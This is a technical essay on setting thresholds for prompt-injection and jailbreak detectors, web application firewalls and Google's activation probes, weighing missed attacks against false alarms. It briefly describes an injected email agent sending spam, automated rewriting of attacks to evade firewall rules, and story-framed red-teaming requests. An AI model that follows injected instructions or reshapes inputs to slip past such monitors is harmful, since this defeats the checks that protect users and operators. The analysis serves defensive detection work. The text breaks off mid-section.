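# Missed attacks and false alarms in adversarial-prompt detection: error costs, canonicalisation and overriding scores

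## How error costs and base rates set a detector's threshold

A large language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and attackers exploit this. Prompt injection means placing instructions in an input or a document to redirect a model from its task. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by what they subvert. An injection derails the task that an application has set, and it need not ask for anything the model would normally refuse. A jailbreak gets round the model's safety training and may not involve an application at all. In the paper's example of an injection, an email assistant with permission to send mail reads hidden instructions in a stranger's message and sends out spam that its user never approved.

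One common defence is a detector, a classifier that scores every input before it reaches the model. The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. In the simplest arrangement, the application blocks flagged inputs and forwards the rest unchanged.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is an attack that it lets through, and a false alarm (false positive) is a harmless input that it flags. Recall is the share of attacks caught, and the miss rate is the share missed, so the two add up to one. The false-alarm rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, called its operating point, and the choice of threshold depends on what the errors cost and how often attacks occur.

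### What each error costs

A miss is usually treated as the worse error because its effects can be irreversible, whereas a false alarm seems only a nuisance. An agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger, for example, cannot get it back. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that in systems that reason over several steps and call outside tools, an injection can carry over from one step to the next and trigger unauthorised tool calls or expose data.

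The cost of a miss should be the average damage across all misses, rather than the worst case, because an attack that gets past the detector often fails against the model behind it. If one missed injection in ten does $5,000 of damage and the other nine do none, a miss costs $500 on average. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once it evades the detector and do not measure any later harm. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, likewise interprets its detection rates as attack prompts caught rather than harmful outputs prevented.

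*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, reduced trust in the safeguard and extra operating expense as harms of false alarms. It gives them as reasons for its choice of metrics but does not measure them. When a detector blocks a prompt at the gateway, the model never sees it, so the user cannot clarify the request to the model. Users who are blocked repeatedly may switch to another product, though this effect is hard to measure. If the detector sends alerts to a security team, false alarms also take up the team's attention, leaving less for later alerts.

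### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Let C_FN be the cost of one miss and C_FP the cost of one false alarm, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a particular input is an attack, given everything the detector can observe about it. Flagging the input is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is an attack, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper action when

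p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and rearranging gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold is a one-half probability that the prompt is harmful. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the threshold drops to 1/101, just under 1%. An operator with those costs should block even a prompt that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard reference for this rule, makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

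Elkan also covers the case where correct decisions have costs. C_FP is then the cost of flagging a harmless input minus the cost of passing it, and C_FN is the cost of passing an attack minus the cost of flagging it. Suppose an analyst reviews every flagged input at a cost of 1, and an attack that gets through does damage of 100. The review costs 1 whether the alarm is real or false, so C_FP is 1, C_FN is 99, and the threshold is exactly 1%. If the review cost more than the damage, flagging an input would always cost more than passing it.

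Elkan warns that people who fill in such cost tables often measure the entries from different starting points. For example, a published table for bank loans assigned a cost of 0 to turning away a bad customer and 1 to turning away a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. A detector's table would contain the same kind of mistake if it recorded a caught attack as a gain of 100 and a missed attack as a loss of 100. This counts the damage twice and makes the cost ratio double what it should be.

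The rule assumes that p is known. What a detector actually supplies is evidence, and the weight of that evidence is the likelihood ratio L: how many times more probable the observed score is for an attack than for a harmless input. Bayes' theorem combines it with the base rate π, the share of all inputs that are attacks:

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π).

Substituting this into the rule gives an equivalent condition on the evidence alone:

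flag when L > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

In the two factors on the right, costly misses lower the threshold on the likelihood ratio, while rare attacks raise it. With a cost ratio of 100 and one attack per hundred inputs, this threshold is about 1, so any score more typical of attacks than of benign inputs justifies a flag. The threshold rises to about 10 with one attack per thousand inputs and to about 1,000 with one per hundred thousand. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. On the log-odds (logit) scale, where zero means a probability of one half, a cost ratio of 100 lowers the threshold on p from 0 to −4.6. This shift doesn't depend on the base rate, which enters earlier, when the detector's evidence becomes a probability.

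That conversion is easy to get wrong because developers often train detectors on data with a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another by rescaling the odds. Suppose a detector is trained on half attacks and half harmless prompts and is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequency of attacks in that mixture. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1. In traffic with one attack per thousand prompts, the same score means odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. The 1% threshold on the true probability therefore corresponds to about 0.91 on the detector's own scale. Leaving the threshold at 0.5, a common default, would be optimal only if a miss cost 999 times as much as a false alarm.

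Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of attacks has changed, and that attacks and harmless inputs each still look like those in the training data. Attackers have a strong incentive to make their attacks look different. The classifier's probabilities may also be poorly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of a text as independent evidence, tend to output probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank the examples correctly. In that case, he advises choosing the threshold by trying values on data instead of using the formula.

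### A million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Its detector has two settings. The strict setting catches 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The sensitive setting catches 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table gives the costs in units of one false alarm, at the assumed cost ratio of 100 and at two others.

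| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Strict (90% recall, 1% FPR) | 100 | 9,990 | 10,990 | 19,990 | 109,990 |
| Sensitive (95% recall, 3% FPR) | 50 | 29,970 | 30,470 | 34,970 | 79,970 |

If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the total error cost is 19,990 at the strict setting and 34,970 at the sensitive one. Moving from strict to sensitive cuts misses from 100 to 50, which lowers the total by 50 × 100 = 5,000, but it also adds 19,980 false alarms. The sensitive setting has the lower total only if a miss counts more than 19,980 / 50, or about 400, false alarms.

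The threshold rule gives the same answer. The extra inputs that the sensitive setting flags include 50 attacks and 19,980 harmless prompts, so each has about a 0.25% chance of being an attack, well under the 1% that would justify a flag. The choice of setting should depend on these extra inputs. The sensitive setting is still far better than having no detector, which would cost 100,000, so someone who made only that comparison could easily defend it.

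At a cost ratio of 10, running no detector has a slightly lower total cost than the strict setting (the two break even at about 11). The best setting also depends on the base rate. With 10,000 attacks in the million instead of 1,000, the sensitive setting would have the lowest total cost at any cost ratio above about 40. An operator who expects a wave of attacks therefore has a reason to lower the threshold while the wave lasts, even if the cost of each error stays the same.

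### Weights on error rates

"Misses matter a hundred times more" can mean two different things, and the difference is large enough to reverse the choice of setting. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, write out the expected cost that a classifier should minimise. In the notation used here, per input, it is

π × C_FN × miss rate + (1 − π) × C_FP × false-alarm rate.

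Each error rate is weighted by the cost of one such error multiplied by the share of prompts in the class where it can occur. In the million-prompt example, the miss rate has a weight of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and the false-alarm rate has a weight of 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The false-alarm rate therefore has about ten times the weight of the miss rate, although a single miss has a hundred times the cost of a single false alarm. This is because harmless prompts are so much more common that one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is 9,990 prompts, while one percentage point of the miss rate is 10 attacks.

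Suppose an engineer applies the factor of 100 to the rates themselves and minimises 100 × miss rate + false-alarm rate. The strict setting scores 10.01 and the sensitive setting 5.03, so the engineer picks the sensitive one, which raises the real cost by three quarters. In this traffic, a weight of 100 on the rates is equivalent to counting one miss as 99,900 false alarms.

Equal weights on the two error rates also favour the sensitive setting (0.08 against 0.11), because here they imply that a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who picks a threshold for its accuracy on a test set that is half attacks has applied equal weights, perhaps without noticing. Feng and colleagues mention a convention for operators who do not know their costs, which sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of the class sizes. This also weights the rates equally, and there is no particular reason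 to assume, as it does, that the cost of a miss rises in exact proportion to the rarity of attacks. Google had to choose weights of this sort for the attack detectors on its Gemini models. To tell from published weights which error a developer fears more, a reader needs to know whether they apply to rates or to single errors, and at what base rate.

### Alarms that nobody believes

The strict setting flags 10,890 prompts, of which 900 are attacks. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, is about 8%, and the sensitive setting's is about 3%. Both figures are acceptable in the cost calculation, since the threshold rule allows flagging inputs with a 1% chance of being attacks. They may not be acceptable to the person who reads the alerts, a problem computer security faced long before language models.

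Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Two in every 100,000 records therefore belong to an intrusion. If a detector had perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems and must be judged against the expected number of intrusions, since even a tiny fraction of all harmless events can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

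His argument needs a second premise, that people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. He had less evidence for this one. He reported that nobody had run experiments on the question in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Applying those studies to intrusion detection is reasonable, though a security analyst is not in the same position as a control-room operator who has to keep a plant running.

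If the premise holds, it undermines the cost rule's assumption that each false alarm adds a fixed amount and affects nothing else. Suppose the false alarms tire the analysts in the million-prompt example, who then open only half of the strict setting's alerts, at random. They miss 450 of the 900 attacks that the detector caught. At 100 units each, those misses add 45,000 units, more than twice the original total. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later study of the same problem, describes a similar dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on analysts' attention, but it shifts the whole burden of false alarms to users.

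Prompt screening has the same imbalance as Axelsson's audit log. Jacob and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbot traffic contains almost no prompt injections, because users have little reason to attack themselves, so a model provider that screens everything needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests injection detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools, points out that a system that screens every tool output will screen far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

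For agents, false alarms can be counted per tool output or per task. A task may involve many outputs, and one false alarm can be enough to stop it. If a detector flags 1% of harmless outputs and an agent reads 20 of them during each task, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports both the rate per output and the share of tasks with a flagged output for one of its harmless sets. Axelsson also had to decide what to count, and treated ten audit records as one event.

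### Fixing a maximum false-alarm rate

All of this requires someone to state the costs. Feng and colleagues concede that experts often cannot do so, and that in fields such as medicine it may be immoral to try. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that the base rates are also hard to know. The usual solution is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a maximum tolerable false-alarm rate and chooses the test with the highest recall among those that stay within it.

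The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies that test. It flags an input when the likelihood ratio L exceeds a constant, which is set so that the false-alarm rate just reaches the cap. The cost rule produces the same kind of test but sets the constant differently. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the lemma to justify building a jailbreak detector whose score approximates a likelihood ratio. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) reverses the approach by treating a miss as the more serious error, capping the miss rate and minimising false alarms. This would suit an operator who can specify a tolerable share of missed attacks and has enough staff to handle the alerts.

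A cap on the false-alarm rate still implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states it. If the cap leads to a threshold of L = 10 and one input in a thousand is an attack, the operator has acted as though a miss were about 100 times as costly as a false alarm. At one attack in a hundred thousand, the same threshold implies a ratio of about 10,000. A cap of 1% chosen because it sounded small is not based on either ratio. A cap is better founded when it comes from the number of false alarms a team can review. A team that can review 100 per million prompts needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01%.

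Setting the false-alarm cap too low also raises the total cost of errors. Jacob and colleagues evaluate detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where their own detector catches 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, catches 9.4%. The benchmark rates may not carry over to the million-prompt example, but if they did, their detector would miss 347 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 100, the total cost would be 35,699, about the same as the sensitive setting and well above the strict one. The 0.1% cap would have a lower total cost than the strict setting only if a miss were less than about 36 times as costly as a false alarm. However, its precision would be near 40%, so an analyst might keep reading the alerts.

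Setting the threshold so that no more than, say, 5% of a sample of harmless inputs exceed it also does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. The sample rate falls above or below the true rate by chance, so a threshold set right at the limit has roughly even odds of being too low.

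Their remedy is to leave a margin and to compute its size exactly. The developer sets aside n harmless examples that played no part in training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and takes the k-th score as the threshold. With a cap of α, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the cap is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer picks the smallest k that brings this sum under a chosen tolerance, for instance 5%.

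Even setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample, k = n, leaves a probability of (1 − α)^n that the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap α, so small samples cannot support strict caps. If the tolerance for that probability is 5%, a 1% cap needs at least 299 harmless examples, and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. In one of its two settings, *Beyond AUROC* calibrates on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written by people, and evaluates at caps of 5% and 1%. Two hundred prompts are enough for the 5% cap, but a developer who used the highest of the 200 scores as the threshold would still run a 13% risk of exceeding the 1% cap.

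Those figures assume that future traffic resembles the sample. Curated instructions may be tidier than what people actually type, so *Beyond AUROC* also calibrates on prompts from real users and checks the result on a separate set of them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% threshold on the same inputs it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they would in deployment, where the threshold has to be fixed in advance.

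### Spam filtering, where the costs ran the other way

Mathematically, either a miss or a false alarm can be the more harmful error. For the first statistical spam filters, false alarms were worse, because a missed spam message wastes a moment of the reader's time, while losing a message from an employer or a doctor may do serious harm. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues therefore classed a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. They doubted that their naive Bayes classifier gave accurate probabilities, but judged the threshold reasonable after looking through the values it produced.

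Sahami and colleagues then tried the filter on one user's mail for a week. Of 222 messages, 45 were junk. The filter caught 36 of these, missed 9, and flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate messages. A threshold of 99.9% treats one lost message as equal to 999 passed spams, so the three false alarms alone count as 2,997 passed spams, whereas having no filter would have passed only 45. By that measure the filter was far worse than no filter. Sahami and colleagues still called it practical because they had read the three messages. One was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news items that mattered little to the user. They were probably right, and their reasoning shows the limits of giving every false alarm the same weight. Elkan allows the weight of an error to vary in his credit-card example, where approving a fraudulent transaction costs the amount of that transaction.

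In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues defined λ as how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to pass a spam (the inverse of the cost ratio used above), which puts the threshold at λ / (1 + λ). They chose λ according to what happens to a blocked message. If the system deletes it, they set λ = 999. If the system returns it to the sender with a request to resend it to a private address, they considered λ = 9 fair, since resending is somewhat more work than deleting a spam by hand. If the recipient does not mind the sender's extra work, λ = 1 is enough. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, another study from the same period, considers a filter that only marks suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox.

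To compare these cases, Androutsopoulos and colleagues divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of using one, so a value below 1 means the user is better off without it. They tested on 2,893 messages, of which 16.6% were spam. The best configuration reached 5.66 at λ = 1 and 3.94 at λ = 9. At λ = 999, most configurations fell below 1. The ones that stayed above 1 all used one particular number of word features, at which the filter happened to block no legitimate messages. A single false alarm would have pushed them below 1 too. They concluded that the filter was not safe to use where the system deletes what it blocks, but was clearly worth having where a blocked message can still reach the user.

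With λ = 999 and 16.6% spam, a filter that deletes flagged messages needs a likelihood ratio of about 5,000 before it acts, compared with about 10 for the prompt detector in the million-prompt example. Spam was far more common than attacks are in that example, which by itself lowers the filter's threshold, so the difference in error costs more than accounts for the gap. The spam filter's error costs depended heavily on what it did with a flagged message. The operator of a prompt detector can also choose how it responds. If it holds a suspicious tool call until the user confirms it, a false alarm does less harm than if it refuses the call outright, which justifies a lower threshold.

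## Web application firewalls: when one rule match is enough to block

Website operators faced the same choices about thresholds and responses before anyone screened prompts. A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as attempts to slip database commands into a login form (SQL injection). Many firewalls use the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of detection rules from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) counts 319 rules in version 4.0.0 and lists Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare among the companies whose firewalls have adopted the CRS.

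### Adding up points

By default, a single CRS rule does not block anything itself. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to a running total for the request: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. The website's responses have a separate total and a default threshold of 4.

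OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 4 scoring* (2026), a guide to version 4.25, lists the same four point values that version 3 used. The project has since reached version 4.30.0, which *Escalate or Close* (2026) dates to 2 October 2026.

The table shows what happens to three requests at the default threshold and at two higher ones.

| Rules matched | Total | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 10 |
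|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critical | 5 | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Two notices and a warning | 7 | Block | Block | Pass |
| Two critical | 10 | Block | Block | Block |

At the default threshold, one critical match blocks a request. No rule subtracts points, so nothing else in the request can offset the match. Three minor matches can also add up to block a request, although none would block it alone. If the operator raises the threshold to 10, a request with a single critical match gets through. At a threshold of 7, that request still gets through, but one with two notices and a warning is blocked.

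Raising the threshold weakens detection of some attacks more than others. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, and OWASP CRS says a real attempt can easily collect 15 or 20 points, which is enough for a block at 10. A rare attack on the web protocol may match only one rule, and the firewall will then let it through at any threshold above 5. The total depends partly on how many rules the project has written for a type of attack, and that number is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The project therefore advises operators to raise the threshold only temporarily, while they deal with false alarms.

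Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other organisations' websites, offers its own version of the rule set with higher thresholds of 25, 40 or 60. The default is 40, which takes eight critical matches to reach. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request scores 26 against a threshold of 25, and the firewall challenges the visitor instead of blocking the request. At the default threshold, it would take no action. OWASP CRS objects that such high defaults are not a proper implementation and will let attacks through. The scoring supports the claim about missed attacks, because an attack that matches only one rule cannot reach even 25, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the higher thresholds avoid.

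A configuration file proposed at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, gets a similar result by changing the points. To reduce false alarms, it cuts the score for a critical match to 2 points and the score for a warning or notice to zero. With the threshold still at 5, it would take three critical matches to block a request.

The points also leave out how often a rule matches harmless requests. According to Floris and colleagues, experts assign each rule's severity by judging the potential impact of the attack. The decision to block should take account of impact, but also of how strongly a match indicates an attack. Suppose two critical rules each add 5 points and match 20% of attacks, but the first matches 0.01% of harmless requests and the second matches 5%. Their likelihood ratios are 2,000 and 4. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and one request in a thousand is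 an attack, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 10 to justify a block, so only a match on the first rule does.

### Paranoia levels and rule exclusions

CRS accounts for how reliable its rules are mainly through a separate setting, the paranoia level, which determines which rules run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels. Level 1 contains rules that should hardly ever match a legitimate request. Each higher level keeps the rules from the levels below and adds more aggressive ones. The project recommends level 2 for sites that handle personal data and level 3 for online banking, and warns that level 4 flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

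Version 4 moved many rules to higher levels, including some that had been at level 1 despite being specialised or prone to false alarms. An operator who stays at level 1 after upgrading should therefore see fewer false alarms, but OWASP CRS notes that the firewall may also miss some attacks it used to catch.

A higher paranoia level can't make up for a higher threshold. OWASP CRS gives the example of a planned rule against attacks on mail servers, which would be the only one of its kind. With a threshold of 10, the firewall would let such an attack through even at level 3, because the attack would normally score only 5.

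The usual remedy for a recurring false alarm is a rule exclusion, which turns off a rule entirely or only for a particular page or form field. O'Reilly's *How to tune your WAF installation to reduce false positives* advises making the smallest change that lets the harmless request through. OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 2 configuration* (2026) includes an exclusion that permits a normally forbidden header only on an upload page. Such an exclusion leaves all the other rules at full weight, whereas raising the threshold would weaken every rule.

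Exclusions take work to write and maintain. The security firm netnea describes a customer whose large, varied site needed several hundred of them at level 3. When the customer moved to version 4, so many new false alarms appeared that netnea's analysis tool ran into performance problems. OWASP CRS warns that false alarms from an untuned installation may lead its operator to disable the rule set completely.

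An operator can test a stricter level by running its rules without counting their points. The operator can then see in the log which legitimate requests the extra rules would have penalised. By default, version 4 also logs every request that scores above zero, even if it stays below the threshold. For new installations, OWASP CRS describes Christian Folini's method of starting with a very high threshold, even 10,000, and lowering it step by step while removing false alarms.

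### Measured error rates

In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms at each paranoia level. They ran the SQL-injection rules of version 4.0.0 on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests, and tried every possible threshold instead of keeping the default. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rules caught 92.50% of the attacks at level 1, 75.45% at level 2 and 68.55% at levels 3 and 4.

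This is consistent with the claim that higher levels catch more. If the threshold stays at 5, extra rules can only add points, so recall cannot fall. But this comparison holds false alarms at 1%. Extra rules also add points to harmless requests, so the threshold has to rise, and some attacks no longer reach it. The test used the rules as published, while the project expects operators who use higher levels to write exclusions, which would allow a lower threshold.

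The ranking of the levels also depends on the data. Floris and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset, whose harmless inputs were generated SQL queries, and found lower recall at every level: 63.85% at level 1, 66.82% at level 2 and 61.00% at levels 3 and 4. Harmless text is probably harder to tell apart from attacks when both are written in the same language.

Both studies then replaced the project's points with weights learned from labelled examples. On the first dataset, Scano and colleagues used the same rules and the same 1% false-alarm rate, and the learned weights raised recall to about 99% at levels 2 to 4 but made no difference at level 1. A learned weight can be zero, or negative if a match is more typical of legitimate traffic, so one match can offset another, which the published points don't allow. But the training and test requests came from the same sources,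 and a live site would need its own labelled traffic to get the same benefit.

Attackers can also adapt to the rules. Floris and colleagues used an automated tool that rewrites an attack without changing its effect and keeps the versions that score lower. On their version of the first dataset, the rewriting reduced recall from 92.80% to 59.50% at level 1 and from 75.71% to 30.85% at level 4, again with 1% false alarms. Limiting how much weight the learned model could put on any one rule helped on that dataset, raising recall against rewritten attacks to 98.26% at level 4, but it did not help at that level on the second dataset.

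None of the figures above describes the default threshold. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested version 3.3.10 at level 1 with a threshold of 5. The firewall caught 113 of 117 attacks (96.6%) but blocked 15 of 75 benign requests (20%). It also raised alerts on 45 of 57 other cases that the study classes as negative but attack-like. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System for Classifying Web Injection* (2026) reports lower recall, also at level 1, where the firewall missed 109 of the 901 SQL injections that one scanning tool generated.

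In the earlier example of a million inputs with 1,000 attacks and a cost ratio of 100, a false-alarm rate of 20% would bring the total cost to about 203,000 units, twice the cost of having no detector. But the study measured this rate on 75 requests from a test suite, not on a real site's traffic, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.5% to 30.4%. The result is better read as a warning that level 1 can produce many false alarms on unfavourable inputs. Thomas-Reynolds and Butakov summarise a 2018 study in which legitimate users could not register on a website at level 4, the highest level.

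### Cloudflare's prompt-injection score

A firewall can more easily protect a field that accepts only a narrow range of values. *WAPP* (2026), a study of firewall policies learned from traffic, tested a system that learns what normal input looks like for each field and blocks everything else. On constrained fields, the system stopped attacks that had got past CRS. False alarms remained the main limitation on free-text fields, and a prompt to a language model is also free text.

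Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a firewall feature that scores each prompt from 1 to 99. A low score means an attack is likely, so raising the cutoff makes the detector more sensitive, the reverse of how the CRS threshold works. Cloudflare describes scores of 1–19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20–49 as moderate and 50–99 as low. It doesn't say the scores are probabilities, so an operator cannot compare them directly with the threshold formula. It calls a cutoff of 30 a good balance for most applications but gives no error rates to support this.

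One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks prompts that score below 20. Another responds to prompts that score below 40 with a managed challenge, which checks whether the visitor is human. If someone's harmless prompt scores 35, completing a check is a much smaller nuisance than being refused.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the threshold. Suppose that blocking a harmless prompt costs 1 and missing an attack costs 10. If the only choices are to block or to pass, the operator should block when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Now add a challenge that costs a harmless user 0.05 and stops half of all attacks. Challenging a prompt is better than passing it when

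p × 0.5 × 10 > (1 − p) × 0.05,

which is true when p is above about 1%. Blocking becomes better than challenging at about 16%, where the attacks that would get through the challenge start to cost more than the extra false alarms from a block. The operator should therefore pass prompts below 1%, challenge those between 1% and 16%, and block the rest.

In this example, a challenge inconveniences a harmless user 5% as much as a block, so it justifies a lower threshold than a block only if it stops more than 5% of attacks. If it stopped 1%, it would not be better than letting the prompt through until the probability of an attack reached 33%, and blocking would have become the better choice well before then. A challenge may stop a script that sends thousands of prompts, but a person typing a jailbreak can complete it, as can an innocent user who has pasted in a document with hidden instructions.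 A challenge may also disrupt a legitimate automated program as much as a block would.

Logging is milder still. Cloudflare suggests that operators first log prompts scoring below about 40 without acting on them, review the results, and start blocking once they have chosen a cutoff. Logging doesn't disrupt users, and it lets operators check how many of the flagged prompts were harmless. It is much less useful for finding misses, because an attack that scores 60 never appears in a log of prompts below 40. Operators would have to find such attacks another way, for example by reviewing a sample of high-scoring prompts.

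### Requiring a second signal

Another of Cloudflare's rules blocks a prompt only if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score, which estimates whether the sender is automated, is below 20. A similar rule requires an injection score below 40 and personal data detected in the prompt. Both rules use a more sensitive injection cutoff than the simple rule, which blocks any prompt with an injection score below 20, because the second condition removes some of the extra false alarms.

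The second condition also causes misses. In the million-prompt example, the sensitive setting caught 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Suppose 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts have a low bot score, and the bot and injection scores are independent within each group. Requiring both signals reduces recall to 57% and the false-alarm rate to 0.15%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is about 5,800 units, compared with 10,990 for the strict setting and 10,000 for no detector, so the second signal makes a detector worth running. But at a cost ratio of 100, the total is about 44,500, more than twice that of the strict setting, because 430 attacks get through.

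The calculation also assumes that the two signals are unrelated, which may be wrong. If most harmless prompts that resemble injections come from automated testing, for example, the bot score will remove fewer false alarms than calculated. Cloudflare calls an injection attempt from an automated source a strong signal of a real attack, but how strong it is depends on how many of an application's legitimate users are programs.

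An operator can use the simple rule and the combined rule together. The firewall then blocks a prompt that scores 15 whoever sent it, but blocks one that scores 25 only if it also appears to come from a bot. CRS at its default threshold works in much the same way, since a critical match is enough to block a request but a notice needs other matches. Microsoft's Azure firewall gives operators a stronger override. It runs the operator's own rules before the core rule set, and if one matches, it blocks or allows the request on that basis alone. A rule that allows a request can therefore override any number of critical matches that would have followed.

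## Google's Gemini probes: choosing weights for misses and false alarms

Firewall rules and Cloudflare's prompt score both work on the text of a request. A company that runs its own language model can also use the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it reads a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little to the computation needed to answer a prompt. Having a second model of similar size read every prompt could double that computation.

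Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and say their findings informed the ones Google deployed. They published the weights they gave to each kind of error, and the results under an earlier set they abandoned.

### Training and test data

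The training set had 3,175 prompts, about 62% of them attacks. An attack here can be an undisguised request for help with hacking. The researchers tested the probes on nine separate sets of prompts, four harmless and five malicious.

Two of the harmless sets represent ordinary traffic. One consists of short coding prompts, and the other of coding requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The remaining two sets contain hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that closely resemble attacks. A typical hard negative is a question about how the attackers in a well-known data breach got in. Some are single prompts, and others are conversations about security that never turn malicious.

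The attacks come in five sets. The first three are short requests, requests placed inside very long prompts, and conversations that escalate over several turns. The fourth applies published jailbreaks to the short requests. For the fifth, automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so the researchers used another model to check that Gemini's answer was still harmful. A miss on this set is therefore closer to real damage than a miss on the other four.

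Every probe in the study scores the tokens of a prompt and combines the scores into one number, and the designs differ mainly in how they combine them. Training starts from random values set by a number called a seed, and different seeds produce probes of different quality. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, an additional group of prompts that they also used to set the threshold.

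Picking the best seed helped less than picking a good design. It lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, and by a median of 0.3, while the gap between the simplest linear probe and the best design was about 4 points. For some designs, the validation set was also a poor guide to which seed would do best on the test set. For one design that averages over the whole prompt, the chosen seed had a test error of 3.5%, although the best of the 100 seeds reached 1.8%. According to Kramár and colleagues' overview of their data, the validation set contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts, so performance on long prompts did not affect which seed they chose.

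### What the weights imply about costs

The weighted error gives a weight of 5 to misses, 2 to false alarms on hard negatives and 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic:

(5 × miss rate + 2 × hard-negative false-alarm rate + 50 × ordinary false-alarm rate) / 57.

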